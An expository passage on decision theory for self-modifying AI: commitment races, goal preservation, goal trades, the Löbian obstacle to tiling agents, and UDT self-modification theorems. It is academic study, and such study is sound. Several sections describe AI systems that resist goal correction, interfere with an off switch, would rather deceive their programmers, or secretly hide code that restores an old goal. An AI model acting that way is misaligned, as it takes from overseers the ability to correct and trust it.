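An updateless agent will carry out some threats at a loss to itself when other agents would drop them. In an example from LessWrong, Alice has told Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. If he then steals something small, Alice would let it go under CDT, because revenge would only add to her losses. Suppose she loses 10 from the theft and another 50 from taking revenge, and that Bob steals from vengeful people 2% of the time and from others half the time. An updateless Alice takes revenge, because vengeful people lose 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 on average, while others lose 0.5 × 10 = 5.

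This policy is much less attractive if Bob reasons the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw out his steering wheel wins. Let the payoffs be as follows.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 1 | 0 |
| Keep going | 3 | −10 |

Suppose each driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has already thrown out his wheel, and expects any driver who still has a wheel to swerve. Throwing out the wheel has an expected payoff of (0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 10) = 1.7, and keeping it has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. So both drivers throw out their wheels and lose 10.

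An agent that studies its opponent may discover that the opponent has already committed, and the agent will then have to give way. It therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought very much. Moving first in this sense has little to do with which agent acts earlier in time. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once.

He imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but that adopt different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. One uses the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. If they are dividing $100 and the Nash AI can't use more than $50, the Nash solution gives each AI $50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash AI $33.33 and the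 other AI $66.67. Each AI therefore sees the other as demanding more than its fair share, and both are committed to punishing that.

An obvious objection is that a capable AI would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the AI is under pressure to commit before it has finished thinking, when it may be less wise than the people who built it. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He answers that a program can bind itself just by changing its code, and can more easily convince others that it has done so. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and later being glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

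An agent that commits early may also have overlooked a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes a driver playing Chicken against a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy perfectly. He will swerve if her policy is to drive straight whatever he does, so she commits to that policy and expects a payoff of 3. Then he drives straight at her, and she considers for the first time that he may be "crazy", meaning he never swerves.

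A closed-minded driver keeps to her plan, while an open-minded one works out what her prior should have been if she had thought of this earlier, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If the predictor is crazy with probability *c*, then with the payoffs above, always keeping going is worth 3(1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 3 − 13*c*. Giving way when he drives at her is worth 0, because a normal predictor will foresee it and keep going, as a crazy one would. The open-minded driver should therefore give way if *c* is above 3/13, or about 23%.

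This leaves her open to manipulation. A sane predictor can drive at her because the sight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. The post shows that no way of revising the prior can both always prevent this and always choose the policy that the revised prior rates best. It favors choosing the best policy, even though a clever opponent will sometimes exploit that choice.

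## Which parts of itself an AI would keep: goals, decision rule and prior

An AI that can rewrite how it chooses could also rewrite what it values. Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known argument that it usually won't. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that almost any advanced AI that pursues goals will protect its utility function, the formula that scores each outcome by how much the AI values it.

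### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose an AI values only paperclips and can make 1,000 of them from its stock of wire. Someone offers it a code change that would make it value only thumbtacks, and it could make 1,500 of those.

| Goal installed | Paperclips made | Thumbtacks made | Score by the present goal | Score by the installed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
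| Thumbtacks | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The AI hasn't changed yet, so it compares 1,000 paperclips with 0 and refuses. *Preference stability*, an online entry, gives a human example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone murdered and can foresee that the pill would lead to murders. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that the argument covers only final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. For example, the AI would stop buying wire if it found a better material for paperclips.

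The argument works only if the AI uses its present goal to score the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three ways of scoring it. Let *h*ₖ be everything that has happened up to step *k*, *u*ₖ the utility function installed at step *k*, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A "hedonistic" agent judges each step by the utility function it will have by then:

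E[*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …].

A "realistic" agent judges every step by the utility function it has now:

E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …].

An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions, no matter what new code it installs.

In the example, only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent compares 1,000 with 1,500 and switches to thumbtacks. It would do even better by installing a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible score. The ignorant agent expects to make 1,000 paperclips either way, so it is indifferent and might accept the change by accident.

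Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will choose equally well by its original utility function. Installing a policy that would choose worse in some situation that might arise would lower the expected total utility, so an optimal version of the agent won't do it. Any policy it does install must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next change. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it gains by doing so, and the later proof also covers modifications that leave the agent no better or worse off.

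The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A less capable AI might want to keep its goals but not know how to improve itself without altering them. The proof also assumes that the agent's modifications don't affect how its surroundings respond, which is false if someone reads its code and reacts to it.

### The same goal with a different rule

Suppose the AI uses causal decision theory (CDT) and plays Newcomb's problem for paperclips instead of dollars, with a perfect predictor that will scan its code tomorrow. If the AI valued thumbtacks, it would melt down any paperclips it won.

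| Code installed today | Paperclips in the end |
|---|---|
| Paperclip goal, takes both boxes | 1,000 |
| Paperclip goal, takes one box | 1,000,000 |
| Thumbtack goal, either rule | 0 |

The AI keeps its goal and replaces its decision rule because both choices lead to more paperclips. A stable goal therefore doesn't require a stable decision rule. The hedonistic agent can do the reverse, keeping its decision rule while exchanging one goal for another.

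In practice, though, an AI might change its goal to change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose. If the AI could edit its goal but not its rule, it could add a bonus worth 1,001 paperclips for leaving the transparent box behind. Under CDT, taking one box would then be worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,001 and taking both would be worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, where *q* is the probability that the opaque box is full. The AI would take one box, but its new goal might later lead it to leave paperclips behind where there was no predictor.

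In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro (2009) credits Carl Shulman with a similar case. An AI might make itself value revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show an opponent the new code to deter an attack. Omohundro gives two other exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to its own contents, or it might take up so much storage that the AI deletes parts it doesn't expect to use.

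### Goals for sale

Sometimes another party cares about an agent's goal itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine a villain with a neuroscanner who will destroy everything an agent values unless it adopts a different utility function. The agent can't pretend to have the new goal, because the villain can check. In Yudkowsky's classification, this problem is algorithm-dependent, since the payoff depends on the agent's utility function as well as its choices.

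Miller and colleagues conclude that a rational AI should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to serve its present goal better. Usually, a change will do so only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe what it values. Bostrom suggests that an AI might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, so that others will make deals with it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes an AI so poor that it lets a marketer pay it to start valuing the promotion of his products. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies and visibly makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips, as its original goal required.

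An AI that gives up part of its goal in a deal may later give up the rest on terms it would originally have rejected. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer ally by each adopting a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 100 of each product, while surrender would leave 500 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared goal, war is worth 100 and surrender 250, so both surrender. With its original goal, the paperclip maximizer would have preferred war by 100 to 0.

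The paperclip maximizer could have protected itself by adding a clause to its new goal that forbade any later change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal. But Miller and colleagues note that allies will trust a new goal less if the AI has left itself an easy way to erase it. Anyone who pays the AI to change its goal also has to watch for fraud, because the AI does best by taking the payment without really changing. It might hide a program that later restores its old goal.

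Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to make few such sales. At the other extreme, they think AIs that compete fiercely to survive might give up nearly all their original goals. That prediction assumes the AIs can't agree to limit the competition, and whether they can seems hard to know in advance.

### Open offers and predicted ones

Miller and colleagues leave aside the AI's decision theory, but it can change whether the AI makes these sales. Suppose again that the AI will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it switches to thumbtacks. A buyer can make another 5,000 paperclips in a place the AI can't reach.

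If the buyer openly offers to scan the AI tomorrow and pay if it has switched goals, switching causes the payment. CDT, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) all value switching at 5,000 and keeping the goal at 1,000, so they recommend the sale.

Suppose instead that the buyer scanned the AI yesterday and made the 5,000 paperclips only if he predicted that it would switch today. His predictions are right 99% of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the paperclips already exist. Under CDT, switching is worth 5,000*q* and keeping the goal is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000, so the AI keeps its goal. Under FDT and UDT, switching is worth 0.99 × 5,000 = 4,950 and keeping the goal is worth (0.01 × 5,000) + 1,000 = 1,050, so the AI switches. A CDT agent that learned of the buyer before the scan would install a rule that makes it switch too.

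The buyer could also toss a coin, as in the counterfactual mugging. On heads, he asks the AI to switch for nothing. On tails, he makes 5,000 paperclips if he predicts that the AI would have switched on heads, and this time his prediction is perfect. An AI that would switch gets no paperclips on heads and 6,000 on tails, an average of 3,000, while one that would refuse always gets 1,000. A UDT agent therefore gives up its goal even after it sees heads. An FDT agent that follows the 2017 formula does too, while a CDT agent refuses.

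Threats reverse the pattern. Suppose a blackmailer will destroy all 1,000 of an AI's paperclips if it refuses to switch, but leave it 200 if it switches. He threatens every AI that he predicts would give in and, by mistake, 1% of those that wouldn't. Once threatened, an AI using CDT compares 200 paperclips with 0 and gives in. An AI using FDT or UDT compares the 200 it would have under a policy of giving in with the 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 it would expect under a policy of refusing, so it refuses.

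| | CDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Open offer | Switch | Switch |
| Payment based on an earlier prediction | Keep | Switch |
| Request after the coin lands heads | Keep | Switch |
| Threat based on a prediction | Switch | Keep |

The UDT agent has no reason to change its decision rule in any of these cases, but it gives up its goal in three of the four. Even if designers found a perfectly stable decision rule, they would still have to consider who might offer the AI something in exchange for giving up its goal.

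### Faults the AI would not see as faults

An AI that loses poker games it is trying to win has a reason to improve its play, but an AI that wants paperclips when its designers wanted human happiness has no reason to change its goal, because nothing is wrong by its own standard. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, argues that decision rules and priors can be like goals in this way. If two AIs have different decision rules or priors and each wants to keep its own, neither will correct itself to match the other. He gives this as a reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied decision theory and not computer vision, where a sufficiently advanced AI would fix its own mistakes.

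His example of two such rules is UDT and son of CDT, the successor that a CDT agent builds to handle later predictors. In the earlier game with predictors on Sunday and Tuesday, an agent using son of CDT takes both of the Sunday predictor's boxes because it calculates that taking only one would cost it $1,000. A UDT agent takes one box and calculates that a rule of taking both would cost it $999,000, so each agent prefers the rule it already has.

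The same thing happens with priors. Suppose a successor will state a probability *q* for some event, and will lose (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. An AI that gives the event a probability of *p* expects the successor to lose

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the AI expects a loss of 0.16 from a successor that agrees with it and 0.52 from one that says 0.2. An AI that starts at 0.2 expects exactly the opposite.

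Shared evidence often brings the beliefs of two AIs with different priors closer together, so a bad prior does the most damage where evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky's example is Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an enormous but very improbable threat. If a stranger threatens to destroy 10²⁰ paperclips and the AI assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² to that happening, the expected loss is 100 million paperclips. The AI will hand over 1,000 paperclips to prevent it, and may see nothing wrong with the prior behind that choice.

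### Leaving the decision rule for later

In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that these faults won't go away on their own. But he thinks designers could build an AI that defers to human judgment, or to what people would judge after more thought, so its first decision rule and prior would be provisional. Designers already need an AI to defer to people about values, and he expects the same techniques to work for decision theory. He also doubts that a provisional rule would cause a catastrophe in the meantime, because problems such as blackmail don't seem to arise for the kind of AI he has in mind. That is plausible for an AI that people supervise closely, but less so for one that bargains with programs that can read its code.

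An AI might also revise its decision rule by weighing arguments as philosophers do, without using its present rule to rank the alternatives. Someone would first have to specify what counts as weighing arguments well, and philosophers have not settled that even for Newcomb's problem.

Deference also conflicts with goal preservation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to change it. If the paperclip maximizer's programmers decide they wanted thumbtacks, it will compare the 1,000 paperclips it would make with its current goal to the none it would make with the new one, and will sacrifice up to 999 to stop them. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns about human values has a similar reason to remove the part of itself that learns. An agent may also have a reason to interfere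 with its off switch if it has a preference about when it is shut down. Thornley (2025) describes two theorems showing that, under conditions that look innocuous, agents will rarely lack such a preference.

Programmers with enough power over the AI can still get it to accept a correction. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer whose worried programmers might turn it off. It would rather make some paperclips than none, so it gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function. It would have preferred to deceive them, and it changes its goal only because it calculates that they would probably catch it.

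A more promising approach is to give the AI a fixed goal that refers to what people want. Suppose the AI values making whichever product its programmers want, and thinks paperclips and thumbtacks are equally likely. If it guesses, it will make 500 of the right product on average. If it waits for instructions and makes 10 fewer because of the delay, it will make 990. It therefore prefers to wait for the instruction, which changes its beliefs but not its goal. However, it will also preserve any mistake in how the programmers defined "what people want". If they defined it as whatever instruction someone last typed, the AI could type an easy one itself.

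An AI may resist a new decision rule less strongly than a new goal. In the two-predictor game, son of CDT expects to lose only $1,000 by becoming a general one-boxer, so its designers could easily compensate it for the change. But in Retro Blackmail, a CDT program certain that the researcher expected it to pay him would give up $49 million to avoid adopting a rule against paying.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an online essay, describes what can go wrong when an AI revises its values until it no longer wants to change them. For example, an AI might be trying to reconcile respect for human cultures with respect for individual freedom. If an error makes it drop one of the two, the conflict disappears, and the AI has little reason to bring the lost value back. The result is "self-referentially stable, but not nice". A paperclip maximizer that would turn people into paperclips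 can also be stable, since it can approve of its own goal, decision rule and prior, and build only successors that share all three. Arbital warns that this is no reason for designers to prefer unstable agents, whose goals could just as easily change for the worse.

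## Proving that a modified successor can be trusted

Everitt and colleagues' proof that a realistic agent keeps its goal assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. An AI that builds a more capable successor usually can't know this in detail. If it could work out every choice the successor would make, it would have little reason to build one. Similarly, a programmer who could predict every move of her chess program could play at least as well as the program. Even if she can't predict its moves, she may have good reason to expect it to win, because she knows how it chooses them.

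Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires a theory of self-modification to let an agent trust a successor whose particular actions it can't foresee, by reasoning about how the successor decides. Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other in any of a specified range of ways. The two agents may be the same program at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to change it in their later versions, so it repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

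### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Each agent uses a formal system *T* and has a goal *G*, for example that nobody comes to harm. It takes an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*. Suppose such an agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system but runs on a faster computer.

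1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that building it achieves *G*.
2. The agent can't list what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*.
3. So for every action *b* that the successor takes, □(*b* → *G*) is true, where □ means "*T* has a proof that".
4. To conclude that these actions really achieve *G*, the agent needs to prove □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every action *b* the successor might take.
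5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this about an action only if it can also prove *b* → *G* itself.

The agent could therefore prove that the successor's proofs about all possible actions are correct only if it could already prove that every possible action, even releasing a poisonous gas, achieves *G*. The same problem arises for any statement. For example, a system that could prove "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true.

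If the successor showed the agent a finished proof about one action, the agent could check it line by line. The obstacle appears when the agent has to approve proofs before seeing them.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can trust a successor that uses *T*₉, which can trust one that uses *T*₈. The tenth successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even if it has a faster computer.

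An AI that rewrites its own code has the same difficulty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an AI can't even affirm that the reasoning it used before the rewrite was sound.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. One such sequence uses systems numbered *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on. Each *S*ₙ consists of Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever *S*ₙ₊₁ proves is true, unless the number *n* encodes a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself, in which case *S*ₙ is Peano arithmetic alone. Each system can check that its own number encodes no such proof, so each can trust the next.

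If set theory is consistent, all these systems are consistent too. But Löb's theorem implies that each of them proves that set theory is inconsistent. In effect, each system proves that the chain of trust must stop somewhere, when in fact it never does. An agent that relies on such a system therefore relies on one that proves something false.

If every agent trusts its successor, *G* can also go unachieved forever. Suppose *G* requires some agent to press a button eventually. An agent that trusts its successor can prove that the successor will make sure this happens, so it builds the successor and leaves the button alone. Each successor does the same, so nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

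*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a different arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then has the easier problem of judging only whether the second has justified a particular action. A self-modifying AI could similarly be forbidden to rewrite certain parts of its code. A commenter under Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description from late 2024, wanted researchers to make a similar assumption, that some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed. Demski replied that designers who don't know what algorithm a system has learned can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. A fixed top level limits what the AI can change about itself only if the designers know that everything capable of changing that level is under control.

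The agent could also prove something weaker. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) finds that basic tiling seems to work if the agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. In the argument above, the agent reaches this conclusion by step 3, without assuming that proofs in *T* are reliable. Someone who believes that *T* proves only truths can then infer that the successor's actions will be safe, though the agent doesn't infer this itself. Payor links to someone who suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

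*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem relies on self-referential sentences and on three conditions, which can be stated in terms of belief: an agent that believes P and "if P, then Q" also believes Q, an agent that believes P believes that it believes P, and an agent believes every theorem of its own logic. Standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three conditions, and the paper shows that these logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem and, it argues, still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

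*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they must start from arbitrary assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe and for how reliable its memory is. This objection to relying on proof is strong for a claim such as "nobody will come to harm", but weaker for a claim about how the successor's code works, which depends on far fewer assumptions about the world.

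Demski has lost interest in proof-based tiling, as he explained in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that the solutions they need look less suspicious. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a safety proof for every action.

### Effective policies and fairness

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without having to become confident of every statement. He did not show that any particular kind of agent would preserve itself. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of this for updateless decision theory (UDT). Their sketches cover both UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy at once, and UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately.

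In their model, a **self-modifying action** forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. Each such action has a lookalike that leaves the agent unchanged. For instance, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or go through the same motions without altering the circuits.

In the earlier example, a program learns on Monday that a perfect predictor will scan it on Tuesday, and it faces Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. On Monday it can leave its code alone, edit the code to take one box, edit the code to take both, or run a fake edit that changes nothing. Real and fake edits each cost $10.

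The **effective policy** is what the agent will do once its self-modifications take effect. We find it by replacing each self-modifying action with its lookalike, writing in the responses that the action forces, and repeating until no self-modifying actions remain. Suppose the program's policy is to install the one-box edit on Monday and take both boxes on Wednesday. Its effective policy is to run the fake edit on Monday and take one box on Wednesday, because the real edit overrides the original plan for Wednesday.

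**Policy Fairness** is the assumption that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In the example, the program's expected payoff is $999,990 whether it installs the one-box edit or runs the fake edit and takes one box anyway. The assumption fails if somebody can tell a real edit from a fake one and pays only for real ones, or if the villain scans an agent and insists that it adopt a new goal. Any theorem of this kind needs some such assumption, since otherwise the environment could penalize agents for staying as they are.

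Write eff(π) for the effective policy of π. The theorem for UDT 1.1 then takes only a few lines.

1. Let π be any policy that includes a self-modifying action.
2. Since eff(π) includes no self-modifying actions, it is its own effective policy: eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that involves no self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

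In the example, the best policy is to leave the code alone and take one box, which pays $1,000,000. If editing were free, installing the one-box edit would pay the same amount, and the theorem would not rule it out, because it excludes only a strict preference for self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no part of the agent has to trust another part. UDT 1.1 fixes every response in one calculation, so on Monday it already knows what it will do on Wednesday. The proof also relies almost entirely on Policy Fairness and involves very little about how the agent reasons.

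### Trusting a choice before making it

UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses one response while still uncertain about the others, which can give it a reason to modify itself. In the game with red and green buttons, a UDT 1.0 agent that is fairly sure its other press will be red presses red too, which pays at most $5. If it could press green and force its other press to be green, it would expect $10, so it would strictly prefer to modify itself.

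The simplest way to exclude such cases is to assume **Policy Coordination**. This means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each response in that policy, judged by itself, also looks at least as good as the agent's actual response. The button game violates this condition because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single green press looks worse than a red one.

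With Policy Coordination, there is also a short proof that the agent can't strictly prefer a self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. Each response in the effective policy must then look at least as good as the actual response, and none of the responses in the effective policy is self-modifying. Demski and colleagues object that the agent now trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

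Their main theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about what the agent knows of its own decision procedure. In the Newcomb example, let *a* be a response on Monday that doesn't modify the program, and let *x* be a response on Wednesday. E(*a*) is the expected utility given *a*, and E(*a*, *x*) is the expected utility given both. Let *m* be a real edit, *m̂* the fake version, and *f* the response that *m* forces on Wednesday. There are five assumptions:

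- Limited Self-Modification: an edit forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and the forced response is not itself an edit.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a real edit is worth as much as the fake edit together with the forced response, so E(*m*) = E(*m̂*, *f*).
- Faith in Joint Argmax: let *X*₁ be the description "whichever Wednesday response belongs to the best pair of responses". Given only this description of its Wednesday response, the agent expects at least as much as the best pair is worth.
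- Action Coordination: let *X*₂ be the description "whichever Wednesday response looks best by itself". The agent is certain that *X*₁ and *X*₂ pick out the same response.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that its Wednesday response will be the one that *X*₂ describes, because it knows that it uses UDT 1.0.

The table follows the proof for an edit that would make the program take both boxes. "Max" means the highest value over the options in the subscript.

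| Value | Reason | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| E(*m*) = E(*m̂*, *f*) | Fine-Grained Fairness | $990 |
| ≤ maxₐ E(*a*, *f*) | The fake edit is one of the options for *a* | $1,000 |
| ≤ maxₓ maxₐ E(*a*, *x*) | *f* is one of the options for *x* | $1,000,000 |
| ≤ maxₐ E(*a*, *X*₁) | Faith in Joint Argmax | $1,000,000 |
| = maxₐ E(*a*, *X*₂) | Action Coordination | $1,000,000 |
| = maxₐ E(*a*) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | $1,000,000 |

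The last line is the value of the best response that leaves the program unmodified, so the edit can't be worth more than that. For the edit that makes the program take one box, the first line is $999,990 and all the others are $1,000,000.

The third line contains a specific response, which someone outside the agent could fill in with "one box" as the best choice for Wednesday. The fourth line replaces that response with a description, so the agent knows only that it will make whichever choice is best. The final step drops this description because the agent already believed it. The proof satisfies the Vingean Principle because it never requires the agent to know which response it will give.

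A program using causal decision theory fails at Action Coordination because on Monday it rates taking one box on Wednesday as best, but correctly predicts that it will take both. Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this reversal because it evaluates both days' responses from the same prior.

### What the assumptions demand

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax a rather strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. An agent might well be sure that it will pick the best move it can find, but the assumption also requires it to value that move correctly or too highly.

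Even a slight doubt can matter. Suppose that on Monday the program hasn't finished working out what UDT recommends, and thinks there is a probability *d* that it will take both boxes on Wednesday. Leaving its code alone is then worth

1,000,000 − 999,000*d*,

while the one-box edit is worth $999,990. The program prefers the edit if *d* is greater than about 1 in 100,000. At *d* = 0.05, it would rate the edit $49,940 higher.

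When an agent leaves a later choice open, its expected utility is an average over the responses it thinks it might give. This average equals the maximum only if every response with nonzero probability is worth the maximum. An agent with consistent probabilities must therefore either know what it will do or think that all its possible responses are equally good.

An agent can correctly value a future choice without knowing what it will choose. Suppose $100 is behind one of two doors, and by evening the agent will have calculated which one. If the agent is sure its calculation will be right, then learning that it will open the left door would mean learning that the money is there, and the same goes for the right door. In the morning, the agent can therefore value its evening choice at $100, whichever door it will open.

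This example reveals a problem with Fine-Grained Fairness, which also assigns a value of $100 to an edit, made in the morning, that forces the agent to open the left door. The forced choice would be right only half the time, so the edit is really worth $50. The proof still holds, because it needs only that an edit be worth no more than the fake edit plus the forced response. But an agent that used these values would be indifferent between doing the calculation and committing itself blindly, which suggests poor judgment about its own code.

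Limited Self-Modification is probably the most serious restriction for anyone interested in changes of decision procedure. The theorem covers only edits that change an agent's response to a single observation, but an agent that replaces its decision procedure may change its responses to thousands. The theorem therefore does not show that a UDT 1.0 agent would keep UDT 1.0 if it could install a different procedure. The model also assumes that every edit always works, and it excludes edits that depend on the agent's current policy.

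Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax the one-response limit considerably. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience, because a permanent modification affects infinitely many future responses and the agent will never have observed all the consequences.

The proof also requires the agent to estimate its own estimates, since *X*₁ and *X*₂ both refer to the values the agent's calculation assigns. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out.

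### Agents with limited computing power

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also developed "reflective oracles", a mathematical tool that lets an agent hold probabilistic beliefs about agents like itself. Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* that the tool lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent with this ability can foresee its successor's actions in detail, so it never has to trust a successor it can't predict.

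Logical induction, which assigns changing probabilities to mathematical statements a program hasn't yet proved, is closer to a real program's situation. But it doesn't by itself give UDT usable probabilities for the agent's own future beliefs. Sam Eisenstat's modification requires today's probability for a statement to equal the average of the probabilities the program might assign tomorrow. If the program thinks tomorrow's probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, today's should be 0.6.

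A program could satisfy this rule by being certain that none of its probabilities will ever change. If one did change, the program would have no sensible way to respond, because it had given that event a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues conclude that the rule is incomplete and suggest two more. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The second, proposed by Martín Soto, is that a program should believe each instance of a general statement as strongly as it believes the statement itself, even instances too long for it to have considered. They conjecture that some version of these rules would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with limited computing power, but they have not proved one. An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto did not produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues don't think the version of UDT it produced is very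 good.

Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions. According to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic for a physical machine, which might damage itself by accident, and modifications no longer have to be certain to work. He calls the paper an incremental improvement. In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), he traces the paper to Scott Garrabrant's idea of letting instances of UDT communicate, and says that his first informal proof was wrong.

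*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript, tries to weaken the most demanding assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its future best choice by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so an edit can look better than leaving the code alone by at most ε. If ε is $50, for example, the agent might pay up to $50 for an unnecessary edit. The manuscript argues that the error averages to zero over time for an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices and learns from the results. This requires the agent either to satisfy conditions on how its responses interact or to commit to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

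An average that approaches zero is weak protection against a permanent change, because the agent might still prefer an edit a few times early on, before it has learned much, and a single irreversible edit could end the process. The manuscript also keeps the limit of one response per edit and lists relaxing it as an open question.

In late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who was still working on tiling. He also thought that researchers might solve the problem for logical induction without learning much about when people should trust an AI, because the solution would mainly cover AIs whose values are already completely specified. According to *Abram Demski*, a page on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now gives lower priority to perfecting decision theory. He studies when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should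 trust one representing the progress of AI, where both update on what they learn.

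## What trained AI systems do in Newcomb-like problems

The tiling theorems are about idealized agents with explicitly written decision procedures. Most current AI systems learn how to decide through training, which adjusts a program until it earns more reward. In Newcomb-like problems, training can reward choices that leave the program worse off.

### Learning by trial and error

A value-based reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of the average reward each action has brought. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the others. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In these environments, the reward depends on both the action the learner takes and its policy, which may assign each action a probability.

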